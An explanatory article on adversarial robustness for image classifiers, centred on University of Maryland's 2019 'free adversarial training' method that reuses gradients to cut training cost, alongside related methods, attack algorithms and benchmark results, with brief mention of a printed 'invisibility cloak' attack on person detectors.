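# Free adversarial training and the invisibility cloak: University of Maryland work on the cost and reach of robust vision

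## Adversarial examples and why robust training was expensive

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. A person detector draws boxes around the people in a picture. Both fail on pictures that someone has altered to fool them, sometimes so slightly that a human viewer notices nothing. In 2019, computer scientist Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland released two papers on this weakness, one that reduced the computation needed for a defence and another that put an attack on clothing.

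Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced the defence in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. They trained classifiers to withstand small malicious changes with about as much computation as ordinary training, by using each gradient computation twice. They presented the work in December 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Seven of the nine authors worked at Maryland; Christoph Studer was at Cornell University and Gavin Taylor at the United States Naval Academy. Goldstein and his students acknowledged support from three programmes of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The other authors' funders included the intelligence research agency IARPA, the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Xilinx.

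Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) presented the attack in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They computed patterns that lower a detector's scores for the presence of a person, printed them on posters and sweatshirts, and measured how often the person behind the pattern escaped detection. Zuxuan Wu and Goldstein listed both Maryland and Facebook AI as affiliations, Ser-Nam Lim listed only Facebook AI, and Larry Davis, who also co-wrote the defence paper, listed only Maryland. The team acknowledged partial support from Facebook AI. The project page, University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* (2019), is dated 2 November 2019, and the paper appeared at ECCV, the European Conference on Computer Vision, in 2020.

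### Small changes and visible patches

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong. In an early account, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found that a barely perceptible one could make it misclassify the image. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images. Researchers say an attack transfers when it succeeds on a model, dataset or setting it was not made for.

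Researchers did not understand at first why such small changes mattered. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If every value shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The increase is therefore proportional to the number of values, even though each moves by only ε, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

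Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For small changes, the limit is usually a single number, the perturbation budget or epsilon (ε), which is the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a budget of 8 lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. (Papers also write this budget as 8/255 or 0.031.) In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights. Without them, the attack is called black-box, and the attacker must either query the model and observe its answers or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the target.

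The per-pixel budget is partly a convenience. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow adopted it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) because it suits benchmarks, but noted that realistic attackers of vision systems would likely do something harder to describe with such a limit. Their example was the sticker from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues. An adversarial patch covers only one region of the picture, but the attacker may use any colours within it. A standard classifier labelled Brown and colleagues' photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid their printed sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so it did not depend on the scene.

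The Maryland cloak belongs to this second family. Its wearer can choose what to wear but cannot edit the camera's image directly, so the pattern has to work under different lighting, distances and angles. Free training addresses the first family. A classifier trained to resist changes of 8 per pixel is not guaranteed to resist a sticker that changes some pixels by 200, and Brown and colleagues concluded that defending only against small perturbations is insufficient.

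### How an attacker finds the change

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. Each step uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Computing the gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers. An attacker can instead compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and change them slightly to increase the loss.

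The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient rises or falls by the full budget.

A single step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

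xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The clip operation moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. For training, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of ε = 8, starting from a random point within that budget. Without the clip, those steps could have moved a pixel by 14. An attack of K steps is called PGD-K, and each step requires a full forward and backward pass.

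Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Shafahi and colleagues trained a classifier in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and measured 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD-20 with a budget of 8.

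Robust accuracy means little if the attack used to measure it is weak, and PGD can be weak without anyone noticing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to step in. In one model they tested, dividing the raw scores by a constant was enough to restore the gradient and make the attack work, although it changed none of the model's decisions.

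Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack has since become a common yardstick. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard that lists the accuracy of more than 120 defended models under AutoAttack.

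### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change δ to each image, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the average (E) of these worst-case losses low. In practice, for each minibatch of images, the trainer runs K steps of PGD with the current weights, then updates the weights once on the altered images.

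Neither half can be solved exactly for a neural network, so the method depends on PGD finding perturbations close enough to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone, which they supported with experiments but did not prove.

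Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a white-box PGD-20 attack, but only to 86.0% on PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, so most of this model's loss of accuracy under the white-box attack depended on the attacker's access to its weights. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

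The adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues failed on more than half of the attacked images, but it gained its standing because attacks broke most of the alternatives. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them appeared robust because of obfuscated gradients, which disrupted the attacker's search for adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. Some defences first passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient. If that step returns roughly the image it was given, the attacker can run it as normal on the forward pass and treat it as making no change on the backward pass. With this and two related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely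 and one partly. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and the one from Mądry and colleagues still had 47% accuracy under attack.

In later tests, AutoAttack left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at 44.04% accuracy, not far below their own figure, while several newer defences that had been reported to beat it turned out much weaker. Certified defences come with a proof, but only for small perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues cited the first one for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, as guaranteeing 12% accuracy at the rough equivalent of ε = 2.

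Athalye and colleagues endorsed adversarial training with two reservations. Training on per-pixel changes gives only limited protection when the attacker measures distance in another way, and other researchers had found the method hard to carry out on ImageNet.

### What it cost in early 2019

Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per weight update. K-step PGD training needs K + 1, with K passes to build the adversarial examples and one to update the weights. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) gives 5 to 20 as the typical number of steps. The measured slowdown is slightly smaller than the pass count suggests. Shafahi and colleagues timed ordinary CIFAR-10 training at 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training at 5,418 minutes, which is just under 7 times as long, rather than the 8 times predicted by counting passes.

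Taking fewer attack steps was the obvious way to reduce the computation, and researchers had tried it, but the robustness seemed to come from the extra steps. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained against one-step FGSM examples on handwritten digits and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbations, a network trained this way fits the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and has no robustness against PGD. On ImageNet, the best earlier defence had also used one-step attacks in training, and Kannan and colleagues measured its accuracy under white-box attack at 1.5%.

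Training the seven-step model on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a single Titan X graphics card (GPU). ImageNet required far more hardware. Kannan and colleagues used 53 P100 GPUs, three of them as backups, for ten-step training that took about six days. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used thirty steps and 128 of the newer V100 GPUs.

| Training run | Dataset | PGD steps | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
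|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 1 Titan X | about 4 days | about 100 |
| Kannan and colleagues | ImageNet | 10 | 53 P100 | about 6 days | about 7,600 |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 30 | 128 V100 | about 38 hours | about 4,900 |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 30 | 128 V100 | about 52 hours | about 6,700 |

The last column multiplies GPUs by hours, and the three kinds of GPU differ in speed, so it supports only order-of-magnitude comparisons. This much computation also did not guarantee a robust model. Plain PGD training gave Kannan and colleagues 3.9% accuracy under white-box attack, while Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 reached 49.7% against ten-step PGD at the same budget of 16. Both groups trained and tested against targeted attacks, which must push an image into one particular wrong class. These are easier to defend against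 than non-targeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label.

This compute-heavy training method stayed in use through the year. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), which adds a search for a separate perturbation budget for each image, reports 92 hours of training on 64 V100s for the smaller ResNet-50. Few university groups could run such experiments. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 run would have taken about 50 days on a workstation with four V100s.

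## How free adversarial training reuses gradients

For each weight update, PGD training uses all but one of its passes only to attack the images. Each attack pass could also supply a gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues therefore designed free adversarial training to update both the weights and the perturbation on every pass.

### One backward pass, two gradients

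The two gradients are cheap to get together because they share nearly all of their computation. In a simple network, the first layer multiplies the perturbed image x + δ by a matrix of weights W and hands the result, z = W(x + δ), to the next layer. When the backward pass reaches z, it yields a vector g, the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of z. The chain rule then gives:

gradient for the first layer's weights = g (x + δ)ᵀ

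gradient for the input = Wᵀ g

Backpropagation computes the gradients for the deeper layers' weights on its way to g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Ordinary training stops after the weight gradients because it doesn't change the image. Getting the input gradient as well takes one more multiplication, by a matrix already in memory. Most of the computation goes into g, which is computed only once.

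Each shared pass supplies only one attack step, however, and training on one-step attacks had not produced robustness to PGD. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used minibatch replay, in which each minibatch (the small group of images normally used for one weight update) is used for several updates in a row.

### The algorithm step by step

The method has one new setting, the number of replays m, and the name Free-m records it. If ordinary training would make N trips through the data (epochs), Free-m proceeds as follows:

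1. Initialise the weights θ and set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Make N/m trips through the training data instead of N.
3. On each trip, take the minibatches in turn and repeat steps 4 to 7 m times on each one.
4. Run x + δ forward and backward once. Keep the weight gradient, averaged over the minibatch, and the input gradient of each image.
5. Update the weights: θ ← θ − τ · (weight gradient), where τ is the learning rate.
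6. Update the perturbation: δ ← δ + ε · sign(input gradient).
7. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
8. Move to the next minibatch and keep δ as it is.

Step 6 moves each pixel value by the whole budget, four times as far as the steps that Mądry and colleagues used. Since δ starts at zero, its entries can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. An entry at +ε stays there while the gradient keeps its sign, drops to zero when the sign flips, and moves to −ε if the next gradient also has the new sign.

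After the final perturbation update on a minibatch, training moves to the next one, so the model doesn't train on those images with that update applied. In Free-8, the eighth replay therefore trains on images perturbed by seven attack steps, the same number as in PGD-7.

Carrying δ over in step 8 is the least obvious choice, since each new image starts with a perturbation computed for an unrelated one. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, links the choice to universal perturbations, single patterns that can fool a network when added to almost any image. If the leftover perturbation is partly universal, the attack on the next images starts out stronger. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason to expect this and suspected that any non-zero start would do. When they compared starting points in single-step training, a random start worked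 slightly better than the previous minibatch's perturbation. This supports their explanation, although the comparison did not use free training itself. The original method, with its persistent perturbation, is still in use and produced the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

In interpretability research, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a shortcut related to free training, keeping one set of adversarial variables across batches and updating them three times on each. The paper calls this efficient but "not principled", because training might trap the adversary in a local extremum where its loss is no longer informative. For evaluation, the method therefore uses a new adversary on every batch and gives it more steps. The same caution applies to free training, and Shafahi and colleagues measured robustness with separate PGD attacks on the finished models.

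### A worked example

A model with two inputs and no hidden layers is small enough to follow by hand. Take the logistic loss

L = log(1 + exp(−y · w·(x + δ)))

with weights w = (2, −1), input x = (0.5, 0.3) and label y = +1. Let the budget ε and the learning rate both be 0.1, and start with δ = (0, 0). The margin, y · w·(x + δ), is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.70, and the classification is correct as long as the margin is positive.

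The backward pass first finds how fast the loss changes with the margin, which is −1/(1 + e^0.70), or about −0.332. Both gradients are multiples of this number:

- weight gradient: −0.332 × (0.5, 0.3) = (−0.166, −0.100)
- input gradient: −0.332 × (2, −1) = (−0.664, +0.332)

Subtracting 0.1 times the weight gradient moves w to about (2.017, −0.990). Adding 0.1 times the sign of the input gradient moves δ to (−0.1, +0.1), which changes the model's input to (0.4, 0.4). The new margin is 0.4 × 2.017 − 0.4 × 0.990, or about 0.41. The weight update alone would have raised the margin on the clean input to 0.71, so the perturbation caused the entire drop.

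The first weight update was ordinary because δ was still zero. On the second replay, the model trains on (0.4, 0.4), and the weights move to about (2.033, −0.974). The attack moves δ another step in the same direction, to (−0.2, +0.2), and the clip brings it back to (−0.1, +0.1). The margin recovers slightly, to 0.42. In a linear model like this one, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so further replays will not change δ unless a weight changes sign. In a deep network, the input gradient varies with both the image and the weights, so later replays can find a stronger perturbation.

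### Counting the passes

Suppose the schedule is 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images make 391 minibatches of up to 128.

| | Ordinary training | Free-8 | PGD-7 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips through the data | 200 | 25 | 200 |
| Passes per minibatch on each trip | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight updates | 78,200 | 78,200 | 78,200 |
| Attack steps | 0 | 78,200 | 547,400 |
| Total forward-backward passes | 78,200 | 78,200 | 625,600 |

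Free-8 uses as many forward-backward passes and weight updates as ordinary training, and one eighth as many passes as PGD-7. Raising m, the number of times each minibatch is replayed, does not increase the total because the number of epochs falls in proportion.

Reusing gradients saves computation but lowers the quality of the attack. The weights and the perturbation are updated with gradients computed at the same time, so the weights have already changed when the network trains on the new perturbation. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) call this a "stale gradient" problem in *FreeLB*, which presents a later method for language models. The problem affects both updates, since the new perturbation is not necessarily the worst one for the new weights, and the new weights come from a step against the old perturbation. They expected the problem to be more serious with large steps.

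Free-8 also shows the network each image on 25 occasions instead of 200, with eight consecutive updates on the same images each time. Shafahi and colleagues worried that this could cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from earlier data. In their worst case, all the informative images of one class fall in the first few minibatches, so the network sees no useful examples of that class for most of each pass through the training data.

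The Maryland researchers tested replay separately by training on unaltered images. Clean accuracy dropped sharply at large m, but small values had little effect. Even at m = 16, the models were more accurate on clean images than seven-step PGD models on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. PGD training reached 59.87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Free training achieved good robustness with m of 10 or less.

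### The universal version that came first

Free training grew out of *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier Maryland defence against universal perturbations. Other researchers had considered training against these perturbations infeasible because they expected to build a new one from scratch after each weight update. The Maryland group instead kept one perturbation, δ, for the entire dataset and improved it by a step with every minibatch, so the method needed no inner loop.

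Their first version alternated between one pass to update the weights and another to update δ, so it took twice as much computation as ordinary training. They then reasoned that a universal perturbation barely depends on the particular images, so the order of the updates should matter little. They could therefore compute both gradients in one pass, as free training later did.

The shared pass halved the training time but lost some robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, accuracy under a universal attack was 91.8% for the alternating version, 86.1% for the shared one and 9.2% for an ordinary model. On ImageNet, with a budget of 10 and the older AlexNet network, it was 42.0% for the alternating version, 28.3% for the shared one and 3.9% for an ordinary model. Updating simultaneously therefore lost about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on ImageNet, the harder dataset.

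Neither version was meant to stop attacks made for individual images, and the alternating CIFAR-10 model had only 17.21% accuracy under PGD-20. Stronger protection needs a separate perturbation for each image, which can be improved only while that image is in the current minibatch. Replaying the minibatch allows more updates to each perturbation.

### Other ways to save passes

Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues at Peking University and Stanford released a similar idea, *You Only Propagate Once* (YOPO, 2019), within days of the Maryland paper. They started from optimal control theory and observed that the perturbation interacts directly only with the first layer's weights. Their method makes one full pass to get g, the gradient at the first layer's output, then holds g fixed and takes n attack steps using the first layer alone. YOPO-m-n does this m times, adds up the weight gradients and updates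 the weights once, so YOPO-5-3 gets 15 attack steps from five full passes.

Zhang and colleagues described Free-m as essentially YOPO-m-1, except that YOPO changes the weights only after it has finished with the minibatch. The delay is because of momentum, which adds a fraction of past weight updates to the current one. They warned that building up momentum across several perturbed copies of the same minibatch causes serious overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, YOPO-5-3 trained in 476 minutes and reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20, while Free-8 took 667 minutes and reached 47.00%. Shafahi and colleagues then reached 48.03% with the same wider network, larger minibatches and m = 10, so the difference in robustness disappeared with tuning.

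Zhu and colleagues questioned why YOPO's extra steps help. If the first layer is linear, as it was in YOPO's implementation, Wᵀg stays the same throughout the inner steps, so taking several is equivalent to taking one larger step. They also pointed out that the theory assumes a twice continuously differentiable loss, which the tested networks did not have.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) at the University of Michigan reused perturbations over a longer period. They stored a perturbed copy of every training image and resumed the attack from it in the next epoch. This method, ATTA, relies on successive versions of a network being similar enough for old perturbations to keep working. When they carried perturbations through ten epochs on CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch produced as high a loss as a 12-step attack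 from scratch.

Random flips and crops complicate the reuse, because a stored perturbation no longer lines up once the image is flipped or cropped differently. Zheng and colleagues recorded each transformation and reversed it before saving the perturbation. Without the reversal, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. They also reset the stored perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, because the weights change too much early in training for old perturbations to stay useful.

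ATTA with one attack step uses two passes per weight update, twice as many as free training, but on CIFAR-10 it ran for only 40 epochs. It took 134 minutes, compared with 640 for Free-8 on the same kind of GPU, and its accuracy under PGD-20 was about 3 points higher. On ImageNet, the two methods had nearly equal accuracy under PGD-100, at 43.51% for two-step ATTA and 43.40% for Free-4. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that a good starting perturbation can save more time than sharing a pass, at least when the trainer can store one for every image.

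FreeLB, by Goldstein and others at Maryland and Microsoft, applies gradient reuse to language models. Words are discrete and can't be shifted by a small amount, so Zhu and colleagues perturbed their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Each of K attack steps also yields a weight gradient. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the weights only at the end, as if the model had trained on a batch K times larger. All K steps therefore use the same weights, which removes the staleness, but each update takes K passes, only one fewer than PGD.

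Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which reintroduces the staleness because each attack step would run on a slightly different model. Zhu and colleagues proposed keeping the same parts switched off for all K steps.

FreeLB was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, it raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. Free training was less reliable in this setting, and one of its five runs on a GLUE task failed to converge. PGD training failed in the same way on a different task.

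Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) had a similar aim for images in *Fast AdvProp*, but had more trouble with shared passes. The original AdvProp mixes adversarial examples into training to make image classifiers more accurate, but it takes seven times the usual computation. The researchers found that simply recycling gradients made training unstable, and traced the problem to batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs using their mean and variance. During training, these statistics come from the current batch; during testing, they are running averages from earlier batches.

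Attacks normally run with the network in testing mode. When Mei and colleagues reused gradients from these attacks for training, the loss became undefined, which they attributed to the mismatch between testing and training modes. When they used batch statistics for both the attack and training, training accuracy reached 88.0% on adversarial images but only 73.3% on clean ones, although the adversarial images should have been harder. The batch statistics were leaking information about the labels. Shuffling the adversarial images across GPUs fixed the leak and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

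Two further corrections balanced the influence of clean and adversarial images. The final method reached 76.5% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training on the same budget. That small gain depended on the corrections, so a trainer cannot add gradient reuse to just any network without adjustments.

### Does free training generalize better?

Adversarially trained models tend to be much more robust on their training images than on new ones. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, asked whether updating weights and perturbations together reduces this generalization gap. They used a property called algorithmic stability. If the same method trains two models on datasets that differ in a single example, and their expected worst-case losses on any input differ by at most s, then the expected generalization gap is also at most s.

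For standard adversarial training, which they model as finding the worst perturbation exactly before each weight update, they proved:

gap ≤ (b/n) · (1 + 1/λ) · [(2L_w c/b)(εβn + L)]^(1/(λ+1)) · T^(λ/(λ+1)), with λ = βc

For free training the bound is:

gap ≤ (b/n) · (1 + 1/λ) · [2LL_w λ/(bβ)]^(1/(λ+1)) · (T/m)^(λ/(λ+1)), with λ = βc(1 + βc/m + αεψβ)^(m−1)

Here n is the number of training examples, b the minibatch size, T the number of weight updates and α the attack's step size. L bounds how fast the loss can change, L_w bounds how fast it can change when only the weights vary, and β bounds how fast its gradients can change. The constant c sets the learning rate, and ψ is a lower bound on the size of the input gradient.

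With the other constants fixed, the standard bound grows like (T/n)^(λ/(λ+1)), so it does not shrink if the number of updates rises in proportion to the data. The free bound grows like T^(λ/(λ+1))/n, which shrinks in that case. The bounds differ because of how far apart the perturbations in the two imagined training runs can be. In standard training, an exact attack might produce perturbations on opposite sides of the budget for two almost identical models, so the proof has to allow a distance of 2ε at every update. In free training, both runs start a minibatch from the same perturbation and take a few limited steps, so the perturbations stay close when the weights are similar.

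This argument assumes that the loss is smooth and lies between 0 and 1, that the learning rate shrinks steadily, and that the budget limits the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) length rather than the change to each pixel. For free training, it also assumes that the input gradient never falls below 1/ψ.

The theorem applies to a modified algorithm, in which Cheng and colleagues restart the perturbation at a random point for every new minibatch. The original 2019 method carries the perturbation over from the previous minibatch. Their proof uses the restart to give the two runs it compares the same starting perturbation, so it does not apply directly to the original.

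The bounds are also unlikely to be tight for real networks. Cheng and colleagues measured a minimum input gradient of about 0.001, which implies a ψ of about 1,000 and, unless the other constants are very small, a very large λ. The free bound then approaches bT/(mn), the number of passes through the data. For Free-8 on a 200-epoch schedule, that number is 25, so the bound does not constrain a loss that cannot exceed 1. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical comparison rests on upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller gap.

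The gaps in their experiments were much smaller in most cases. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD for ResNet-18 networks trained with a per-pixel budget of 8. "Fast" is single-step training from a random start.

| Training | CIFAR-10 train | CIFAR-10 test | Gap | CIFAR-100 train | CIFAR-100 test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 | 96.0% | 20.3% | 75.7 |
| Fast | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 | 70.3% | 17.3% | 53.0 |
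| Free-2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 | 36.9% | 15.0% | 21.9 |
| Free-4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 | 52.9% | 22.4% | 30.5 |
| Free-8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 | 36.7% | 24.9% | 11.8 |

Most of the reduction in the gap comes from lower accuracy on the training images. Free-2 has a small gap on CIFAR-10 but poor robustness on both the training and test sets, so the gap alone is a bad guide to quality. Free-8 is more convincing because its test accuracy is also 4.5 points higher than PGD-10's. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Free-4 has almost the same gap as PGD-10 (85.3 versus 86.1 points), and only Free-8 and Free-10 reduce it substantially.

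It is unclear whether simultaneous updating causes free training's smaller generalization gap. Cheng and colleagues gave each method the same number of weight updates, so Free-8 made 25 passes through the data while PGD-10 made 200, and a network that sees each image less often has less chance to memorize it. The single-step results also suggest that the number of passes matters. Single-step training updates the perturbation and the weights in turn, and its theoretical bound is comparable to the one for free training. But it also made 200 passes, and its measured gap on CIFAR-10 was 42.5 points, much closer to that of PGD-10 than to that of Free-8. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison in which every method makes the same number of passes.

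## What free adversarial training achieved in its first tests

Shafahi and colleagues tested free training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using white-box attacks that counted any wrong label as a success. On the two small datasets, it produced models about as robust as those from seven-step PGD training, or more so, in roughly a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, it produced a robust classifier on a single workstation, but at the larger of two perturbation budgets that classifier was less robust than one from PGD training with only two steps.

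### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For both small datasets, the researchers trained a Wide ResNet 32-10, a 32-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels per layer, with a perturbation budget of 8. On CIFAR-10, Free-8 reached 85.96% accuracy on clean images and 46.82% under the PGD-20 attack after 785 minutes (about 13 hours). Seven-step PGD training reached 87.25% on clean images and 45.84% under attack after 5,418 minutes (nearly four days).

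In *free adv train*, the code repository for the method, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues also list results under stronger attacks. CW-100 takes 100 steps with a different loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes. The restart attack runs PGD-20 from ten random starting points and counts as successful if any of the runs succeeds.

| CIFAR-10 training | Minutes | Clean | CW-100 | PGD-100 | PGD-20, ten restarts |
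|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free-2 | 816 | 91.45% | 34.57% | 33.20% | 33.41% |
| Free-4 | 800 | 87.83% | 41.96% | 40.35% | 40.73% |
| Free-8 | 785 | 85.96% | 46.60% | 46.19% | 46.33% |
| Free-10 | 785 | 83.94% | 45.86% | 45.79% | 45.94% |
| PGD-7 | 5,418 | 87.25% | 46.52% | 45.29% | 45.53% |

Free-8 leads PGD-7 by less than one percentage point under each of these attacks. The lead under CW-100 is 0.08 points, or eight of the 10,000 test images. The table has no error bars. One of the conference's reviewers requested them, noting that such fast training made them practical (NeurIPS, 2019). The accuracies in the last row come from Mądry and colleagues' public model, so the two networks may also differ in training details besides the method. I therefore read the CIFAR-10 result as a tie on robustness, with a small loss of clean accuracy and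 a large saving of time.

The CIFAR-100 result is stronger:

| CIFAR-100 training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
| Free-2 | 69.20% | 15.37% | 816 |
| Free-4 | 65.28% | 20.64% | 767 |
| Free-8 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| Free-10 | 59.27% | 25.15% | 776 |
| PGD-2 | 67.94% | 17.08% | 2,053 |
| PGD-7 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-100, Free-8 beats PGD-7 by 3.1 points under attack and by 2.3 points on clean images. Overfitting may be part of the reason, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models trained with PGD on this dataset fitted the training images almost perfectly but did poorly on new ones.

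Two-step PGD training (PGD-2) falls between Free-2 and Free-4 in both clean and robust accuracy. Linear interpolation between those two models gives 17.06% robust accuracy at PGD-2's level of clean accuracy, almost exactly what PGD-2 achieved. PGD-2 therefore made the same trade-off between them as free training, but took about 2.6 times as long.

### Choosing the number of replays

On CIFAR-10, raising m from 2 to 8 increased accuracy under PGD-100 by 13 points but reduced clean accuracy by 5.5 points. Raising m from 8 to 10 lowered both. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack also rose and then fell as m increased.

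More replays probably have two competing effects. They give the attack more steps on each image, so the network trains on stronger perturbations, but they also leave fewer passes through the data. On a 200-epoch schedule, Free-2 makes 100 passes and Free-10 makes 20. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked for error bars also objected to the submission's statement that increasing m has no cost, since this could hold only while m stays below the number of epochs. At m = 200, the network would go through the data once, with 200 consecutive updates on each minibatch.

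A second reviewer asked how to tune m efficiently, since it strongly affects both accuracies. Trying several values is practical on CIFAR-10, where the four free runs in the table took 3,186 minutes in total, about 59% of the time for one PGD-7 run.

### ImageNet on one workstation

ImageNet was the more important test of how much compute the method needed. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on four P100 GPUs, or about 200 GPU-hours. The runs by Kannan and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues took thousands of GPU-hours, but those groups used targeted attacks and a perturbation budget of 16, so the accuracies are not comparable.

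With a budget of 2, the results were:

| ResNet-50 training | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | below 0.1% |
| Free-2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free-4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free-6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free-8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

The best value of m for robustness is 4, half the best value on CIFAR-10. Free-6 and Free-8 are worse than Free-4 on both robustness and clean accuracy. Free-2 remains an option for someone who values clean accuracy more, since its clean accuracy is 6.8 points higher than Free-4's.

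The fixed number of passes is a plausible reason for the earlier peak. A typical ImageNet schedule has about 90 epochs, less than half the CIFAR-10 schedule, so with m = 8 the model would go through a harder dataset only about 11 times. A smaller perturbation budget may also require fewer attack steps.

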